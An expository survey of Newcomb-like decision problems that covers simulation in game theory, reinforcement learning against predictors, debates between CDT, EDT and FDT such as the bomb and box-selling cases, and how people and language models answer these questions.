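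It can be hard in practice to run a copy of an agent that can't tell it is a copy. Suppose Alice and Bob each give a trusted third person, Cecile, a program that decides how much to donate to a charity. If the programs only receive a list of numbers and return a number, Cecile can easily run copies that can't tell they are copies. But if the programs must make the payments through the donors' online bank accounts, she would have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

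The copy may also have different interests from the original, since it will receive none of the money and may stop existing as soon as it has answered. One defender of the argument replied that a self-interested agent should want what is best for everyone who shares its identity. A critic answered that he wouldn't agree to be thrown into the sun in exchange for a perfect simulation of himself, because continuity mattered to him.

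The argument for one-boxing works even if the copy cares only slightly about the original. If an agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and as the copy would value each dollar the original wins at a fraction *w* of a dollar of its own, one-boxing is better when *w* is above 0.001. The argument fails if *w* is zero. A copy of a program designed to make money for its owner might well have no interests separate from the original's, but a copy of a person who wants money to spend probably would.

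### Games in which one player can simulate another

In the problems so far, the predictor has followed a fixed rule. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which the predictor is a player with its own aims and can give up some utility to find out what the other player will do.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company called Bobble invest it through an AI assistant. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble has too strong a reason to defect, so Alice declines the offer and neither gains anything.

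Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to run the assistant's program and learn what it will do. The game then has a new equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Alice simulates 5/6 of the time and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, and Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble does equally well on average by cooperating, which earns $25,000 for certain, or defecting, which earns $150,000 one time in six. Alice has no reason to prefer simulating or trusting, because a 7% chance of losing $100,000 is an expected loss of $7,000, the same as the cost of the simulation. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

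If simulation becomes slightly cheaper, Bobble defects less often. Alice doesn't simulate more often, because she still has to trust blindly one time in six to keep Bobble indifferent. More generally, the paper shows that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided that how the simulator breaks ties between best replies doesn't affect the other player.

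Simulation can also make both players worse off. Suppose two people could each earn 100 units from a joint business, and one of them would then protect her share with a password. Without simulation, her partner wouldn't risk guessing the password. If simulation is cheap enough, he can use it to learn the password and steal her money, so she refuses to start the business. In a zero-sum game, the ability to simulate never helps the simulated player.

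These results assume that Alice learns exactly what the program will do, even if it uses randomness. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that learns only the probability of each action. In the paper's version of the trust game, each player gains 20 if Bob cooperates, but if he defects, Alice loses 100 and he gains 100. Bob sends a robot to play for him.

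Bob has no reason to send a robot that always cooperates, because Alice will still trust it if she simulates it and finds that it cooperates 99% of the time. He can lower the rate to 5/6, where Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot. She then can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't run it, and the only equilibrium is again for her to walk away.

Giving Alice a more cautious option can restore cooperation. Suppose she can trust the robot partially, so that cooperation earns each of them 10 and defection moves only 25 from her to Bob. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob than full trust. So he usually sends a robot that cooperates at about that rate, and occasionally one that always defects. If simulation takes few enough resources, both players gain on average.

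### When each player simulates the other

If a predictor runs the agent's program and the agent's program also runs the predictor, each simulates the other without end. Kovarik and colleagues describe a fix that Oesterheld proposed in 2019 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability, each program cooperates without simulating the other. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its action. If that probability is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after 100 levels on average.

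Two programs can also avoid the regress by comparing their texts, each cooperating only if the other's text is identical to its own. But the players must agree in advance on exactly the same program, because even a harmless difference in wording would lead both to defect.

Kovarik and colleagues analyse another arrangement, in which both players watch a single simulation of their game before they choose. One simulation isn't enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have seen the simulation know that they are real and that their choices can't influence anyone later, so they defect.

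The result changes if the simulated players may watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, the device runs another simulation with probability *p* and otherwise makes the players choose immediately. The deepest players choose first, and those above them see everything that happened below. Only the real players' choices earn anything, and the copies care only about those earnings. The probability that a player is real is 1 − *p*, however many simulations it has watched.

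Suppose each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator receives 5. Both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection. A real player gains 2 by defecting. If a copy defects, the players above it see this and defect too, which reduces its real counterpart's payoff from 3 to 1. If *p* is the probability that a player is a copy, cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when 2*p* ≥ 2(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is at least one half.

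This arrangement is provably strategically equivalent to repeating the game, with probability *p* of another round after each one. It therefore has the same weaknesses. Always defecting remains an equilibrium, and one player may be able to force the other to accept an unfair division. Cooperation also breaks down if the device always runs a fixed number of simulations, because players can then count the simulations below them and work out whether they are real.

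### Learning from a predictor's rewards

An agent may have to discover a predictor's rule by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts and learns from the rewards it receives. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies settings where the reward can depend on the learner's policy as well as on its act. The learners estimate each act's value from past rewards and come to favour the acts with the highest estimates.

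They prove that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. For example, a learner might play Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a predictor that samples an act from the learner's current policy. For any fixed policy, box B is equally likely to be full whichever act the learner then takes, so taking both boxes earns $1,000 more on average. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy. If the learner settles on a policy, it will earn about $1,000 a round, whereas always one-boxing would earn $1,000,000.

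Bell and colleagues also show that a ratifiable policy always exists, but that some learners normally can't converge to it and so never settle on any policy. This might happen when the only ratifiable policy is a precise mixture of two acts, because as the learner begins to favour one act, the predictor's response makes the other look better.

A learner might avoid two-boxing by evaluating whole policies instead of single acts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that considers a set of hypotheses and picks the option whose worst expected result across the set is best. The paper reports that this agent chooses the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The agent is a proof of concept for small problems, and it starts with a model of the type of environment it faces, so it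 doesn't have to discover from rewards alone that a predictor is present.

A predictor can also question a copy whose history differs from the agent's. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that, after each act, simulates what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the simulated act matches the real one and loses 1 if it doesn't.

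The environment rewards the agent for ignoring rewards, which seems paradoxical if the agent ignores them because it has learned that doing so increases its rewards. An agent that never takes rewards into account has no difficulty, because it acts the same way whether its history contains real rewards or zeros. One that learns to ignore rewards may fail, because its copy has no rewards to learn from. But real rewards after the first step are always 1 or −1, so an agent that knows the rule and sees only zeros can infer that it is the copy. It can then try to choose what the original would have chosen, although it can't see the original's rewards.

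## What an answer shows about a decision theory

One-boxers often defend their choice by pointing out that they end up with far more money than two-boxers. If people choose rationally in order to get what they want, a theory that predictably leaves its followers poorer seems to be a bad guide to action.

### The argument from winnings

Gibbard and Harper (1978) and Lewis (1981) replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. A one-boxer usually faces a full box B and chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer usually faces an empty one and chooses between nothing and $1,000. On this view, the one-boxer ends up richer because it had better options, even though it took the worse one.

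Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to take only B, rational or not, and whatever their reasons. They also deny that dominance is a neutral standard, because each theory has its own version of it. CDT holds the forecast fixed while it varies the act, whereas FDT lets the forecast vary with the act, and by FDT's standard two-boxing makes the agent worse off. They compare CDT's method to imagining that a working calculator shows the wrong sum while arithmetic stays the same.

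Schwarz rejects this comparison in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A causal theorist who imagines the agent taking one box can also imagine that the agent's decision procedure recommends one box. The theorist keeps only the forecast fixed, and a fallible predictor can be wrong. Both sides therefore agree about who gets more money but disagree about which comparison measures the quality of a choice.

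A bad result is not evidence against a theory if every theory gets the same result. In a problem that Gibbard and Harper made famous, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting in the right city. She values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. FDT recommends staying, which at least saves the $1,000. CDT recommends fleeing if she expects to stay and staying if she expects to flee. Under a version of CDT that Joyce defends, she settles on a 50.05% chance of staying, where the two options look equally good.

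Yudkowsky and Soares then offer to sell the CDT agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict the coin, so following it would give the agent a 50% chance of survival. The agent declines because its calculation treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it already gives itself about a 50% chance, even though it knows that Death will find it. This refusal is better evidence against CDT than the agent's death, because the coin would have improved its chances. But Schwarz says most causal theorists don't accept that CDT gets the well-known cases of this kind wrong.

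### Fair and unfair problems

No theory can win in every problem, because a mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems. They informally define a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. The draft that Schwarz reviewed for a philosophy journal refers to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". The definition has to include counterfactual behaviour because in counterfactual mugging the prize on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails.

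This condition excludes payoffs that depend on which theory an agent uses. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that for every being that fills a box only for CDT agents, one can imagine another that fills it only for FDT agents. *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong* (2026) nevertheless argues against FDT by imagining a government that tortures everyone who accepts FDT. As a reader replied, one could invent such a law against any theory.

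In 2012, a contributor to an online forum devised problems that seem to satisfy the condition but still put timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, at a disadvantage. In one of them, Omega says that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem, and that it filled box B if the simulated agent took one box. A TDT agent reasons that the simulation's choice will match its own, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent works out that the simulated agent took one box, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000. With $999,000 in box A, the CDT agent would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

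The payoffs depend only on which boxes the player takes. But Omega forecasts what a TDT agent would choose, whoever is playing, so only TDT agents face a forecast of their own choice. Swapping the names doesn't expose this bias, because it produces a tie instead of reversing the result. If Omega simulated a CDT agent instead, box B would be empty, and players of both kinds would take both boxes and get $1,000.

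In another of these problems, Omega simulates a TDT agent and puts a prize in whichever of ten boxes that agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie. A TDT agent therefore has at most a 10% chance of winning, but any other agent that can work out what the TDT agent would do can find the prize. If Omega instead simulated whoever was playing, every player would face the same limit, as in Hoang's ten-box problem.

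Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition has trouble with cases like these. Their example is a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. They think one should compare how FDT does in that game with how CDT does in a version that uses a copy of a CDT agent. But they have no general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

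Nomega is also hard to classify as fair or unfair. It rewards people who would refuse Omega, whatever theory they follow. If meeting Nomega is a separate problem, it is unfair, because the reward depends on behaviour in a different dilemma. But if the agent's prior includes both predictors, one can treat them as parts of a single problem whose payoffs depend only on how the agent would answer Omega. That problem is fair, and UDT recommends refusing if Nomega is likely enough. Counterfactual mugging must also be treated as a single problem to be fair, since the heads case alone rewards the agent for what it would do in the tails case. Whether a problem is fair therefore depends partly on which situations its author includes in it.

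Schwarz objects that "depends" is also ambiguous. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If it refers to what would happen if the agent acted differently, a causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in box B. He thinks FDT agents may do better in the long run in many fair problems, but only on a reading of "fair" tailored to FDT. The fairness condition is useful for excluding predictors that target agents for using a particular theory, but one can't use it to show that FDT is correct without assuming much of what causal theorists dispute.

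### A predictor that sells boxes

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent misses a prize but never gives up money it could have kept. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which a CDT agent does give up such money. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

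| Seller's prediction | Contents of B1 | Contents of B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes B1 | $0 | $3 |
| Buyer takes B2 | $3 | $0 |
| Buyer takes neither | $3 | $3 |

Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the buyer's probabilities for these three predictions. B1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and B2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These sum to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one is one half or more. A CDT agent treats the contents as independent of its choice, so it expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from the box it thinks more likely to contain money, and it buys that box.

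Whichever box the CDT agent buys is empty with probability 0.75, so the agent's expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of 25 cents. EDT recommends buying nothing, as do the other theories that recommend one-boxing. Once the CDT agent has paid, it agrees that its box is worth only 75 cents.

A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday for a sale on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A CDT agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average. It can't commit on Monday to buying nothing, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

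Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies for CDT, including that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. But the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time and uses $2.10 instead of $3, the agent still expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller with the source code of a deterministic program could predict it perfectly.

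A buyer could protect itself by choosing a box at random, if the seller couldn't predict the result. CDT doesn't require this, because it never rates tossing a coin above taking the better-looking box. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. CDT then recommends against the toss, because it would cause the boxes to be emptied, and the buyer faces the original problem again.

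The sale closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best, so a defender of CDT can't easily say that the theory isn't meant for such cases and shouldn't be judged by them.

Another defence is that CDT's advice can reasonably change over time, as it does in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has examined the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

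Some causal theorists would instead modify the theory. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, because no option here is ratifiable. An agent sure that it will buy B1 should prefer B2, and one sure that it will buy nothing should expect both boxes to be full, so it should prefer to buy one. Another modification has the agent follow on Tuesday the plan it would have made on Monday. The agent then refuses to pay the 20 cents, but it still buys a box if the sale is the only decision. This modification can also make the answer to Newcomb's problem depend on something trivial. If an agent has to decide whether to eat a peppermint on the day before the predictor examines it, it will one-box, because it now has an earlier decision from which to plan.

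A more promising modification gives the agent several probability distributions instead of one and has it judge each option by its worst expected result. B1 is probably empty under one distribution and B2 under another, so the agent buys neither. The agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under every distribution.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. It is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem because every buyer could have kept its dollar by refusing, whereas a two-boxer facing an empty box could not have won the million by choosing differently. People who refuse also miss a bargain, as a causal theorist can point out, since both boxes are then probably full. But an agent that buys for this reason becomes a predictable buyer and loses money.

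### The bomb

Critics of FDT have looked for cases in which it recommends an obvious loss. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes an agent that must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but visibly contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she had simulated the agent and predicted that it would take the right-hand box, and she left a note saying so. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and the agent will never meet anyone again.

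CDT and EDT recommend going right and paying the $100. FDT recommends going left, because if its procedure gave that answer, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left out the bomb. Always going right costs $100 each time, while always going left kills the agent once in 10^24 cases, so going left is the better policy unless the agent would pay more than $10^26 to avoid death. MacAskill thinks FDT's recommendation violates a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent that is certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

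Schwarz makes a similar objection with lower stakes. An agent can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this agent is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that he can't prove his view from premises that both sides accept.

The main disagreement is about how to count cases where FDT agents do worse than CDT agents. A commenter told Schwarz that FDT agents rarely face such cases, so they still do better overall. Schwarz accepted that this is often true of averages across a population, but he prefers to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how agents came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test.

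In a reply to MacAskill, Demski argued that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it. The bomb problem includes an error rate, which implies that the agent could have faced other outcomes, and Demski would count those too. Counterfactual mugging raises the same dispute, with a $100 loss instead of death. Demski's reply gives people who would refuse to pay Omega no new reason to change their minds.

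*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) offers another defence. It argues that the agent doesn't know it will burn, because the predictor's simulation sees the same scene and the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. If the simulation goes left, the predictor doesn't place the bomb and nobody dies.

The post compares this with a case where an agent wakes up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss and decides whether to take a box. The box holds a prize if the coin landed heads and a fine if it landed tails. According to the post, asking whether to take the box "if the coin landed tails" is pointless, because the agent can't know that it did.

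One commenter proposed a predictor that studies the agent's brain without simulating it. FDT would apparently still recommend going left, but the agent would have no reason to think it might be a simulation. If so, the post's defence doesn't cover every case in which FDT recommends going left. Another commenter replied that the note changes the analysis, because an FDT agent must then choose an answer for each message the note might contain.

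The predictor's protocol also needs to specify what she predicted. If she simulated an agent that saw no bomb and no note, the real agent's response to them doesn't affect her prediction, and FDT can recommend paying the $100. If she simulated an agent that saw this exact bomb and note, FDT recommends going left, and MacAskill's objection applies in full. She also can't leave every possible agent a note that correctly predicts its choice, since some agents would read the note and do the opposite.

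### Other criticisms of functional decision theory

MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't need to run the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, the predictor may only need to know the agent's nationality. FDT then recommends two-boxing, and MacAskill argues that this undermines the theory, because people's reasons for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. But two-boxing looks right for an agent that knows the predictor uses nationality, as it did when the predictor relied on handedness. EDT also recommends it, so this objection is weaker than the one based on the bomb case.

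MacAskill also argues that FDT makes a sharp distinction where there is none. Suppose some physical process both inclines people to one-box and causes money to appear in the box. FDT treats the link as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. If the process gradually became more like a predictor modelling the agent, FDT would at some point switch to recommending one-boxing. He finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

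There may be no fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It is doing the same sums in another notation if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different sums if it means "negative". Both readings fit the machine's inner workings, so FDT's advice might depend on how someone interprets the predictor's symbols. Demski replied that other theories face similar problems. EDT, for example, has trouble with computer programs that can prove too much about their own actions.

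Schwarz's technical objection is to the impossible suppositions that FDT requires. If an agent's procedure in fact recommends one-boxing, supposing that it recommends two-boxing contradicts a mathematical truth. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition implies that box B is empty, but also that it is full. FDT's defenders still need rules that allow the first conclusion and block all others that don't belong.

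Schwarz also describes someone deciding whether to have children. Having them would make the person miserable, but a miserable existence is better than none. The person's father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT recommends having children, because if it recommended against having them, the father would probably have had none. The person ends up miserable for the sake of an existence they already have. One commenter called the story incoherent because each ancestor needs a parent who reasoned the same way. Schwarz replied that he never meant the link between father and child to be certain.

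A more general question is whether FDT evaluates choices or agents. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory we would want a beloved daughter to follow. MacAskill answers that it depends on her world, since we would want her to follow a different theory if followers of FDT were burned at the stake. He suggests applying CDT to acts and characters separately. It might then be best to be someone who pays Parfit's driver, even though paying is a mistake. Schwarz would design a CDT agent with different desires. An agent too proud to give in to threats would refuse blackmail while still following CDT.

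### What people and language models choose

The 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers found two-boxing somewhat more popular than one-boxing. Students given a more concrete version of the problem favoured one-boxing. In *Thinking Through Uncertainty*, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) told 40 undergraduates that a computer program had analysed their choices in earlier games. Box A held 20 points, and box B held 250 points if the program had predicted that the student would take only B. The students read that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found B full, compared with 17% of two-boxers. On those figures, one-boxing is worth 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5. 65% of the students took only B.

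Shafir and Tversky also had students play the Prisoner's Dilemma. When students didn't know the other player's choice, 37% cooperated. Only 3% cooperated after learning that the other player had defected, and 16% after learning that the other player had cooperated. Some people apparently cooperate only while the other player's choice is unknown, so some one-boxers might take both boxes if they could see inside B.

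Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) wrote a set of Newcomb-like questions for language models. Some test whether a model understands the decision theories, and have an answer that every decision theorist would accept. Others test which answer a model favours where theorists disagree. Attitudes differed considerably between models, but each model was fairly consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the first kind of question tended to lean towards EDT. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may answer differently.

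A single answer doesn't show which theory a respondent follows. Someone who follows CDT may take one box because they suspect a trick that lets the predictor change the contents, or because they think they might be a simulation. Someone who follows EDT may take both because they doubt that the predictor is better than chance. The students in Shafir and Tversky's experiment may not have believed the figures they read. A language model may be repeating an answer from its training data. Follow-up questions can help distinguish these explanations.

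| Follow-up question | What the answer can show |
|---|---|
| How likely is B to be full if you take it alone, and if you take both? | Whether the respondent thinks the choice is evidence about the contents |
| Could your choice still change what is in B? | Whether someone who follows CDT has a reason to one-box |
| Might you be the predictor's simulation? | Whether one-boxing could come from CDT with uncertainty about being a copy |
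| How much would box A have to hold before you took both? | How accurate a one-boxer believes the predictor to be |
| Would you leave box A behind if you could see that B was full? | Whether a one-boxer follows EDT, which says no, or UDT, which can say yes |
| Would you pay after receiving the termite letter? | Whether a one-boxer follows EDT, which says yes, or FDT or UDT, which say no |

If a respondent who follows EDT and values every dollar equally answers the question about box A by saying they would switch to two-boxing once it held $300,000, they think box B is 30 percentage points more likely to be full if they take it alone than if they take both. Someone who would take both boxes however little box A held may follow CDT or may think the forecast is worthless, and their answer to the first question would help to show which. Asking respondents whether they would commit to one-boxing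 before the predictor examined them wouldn't separate the theories, because all four recommend committing if the predictor is accurate enough.
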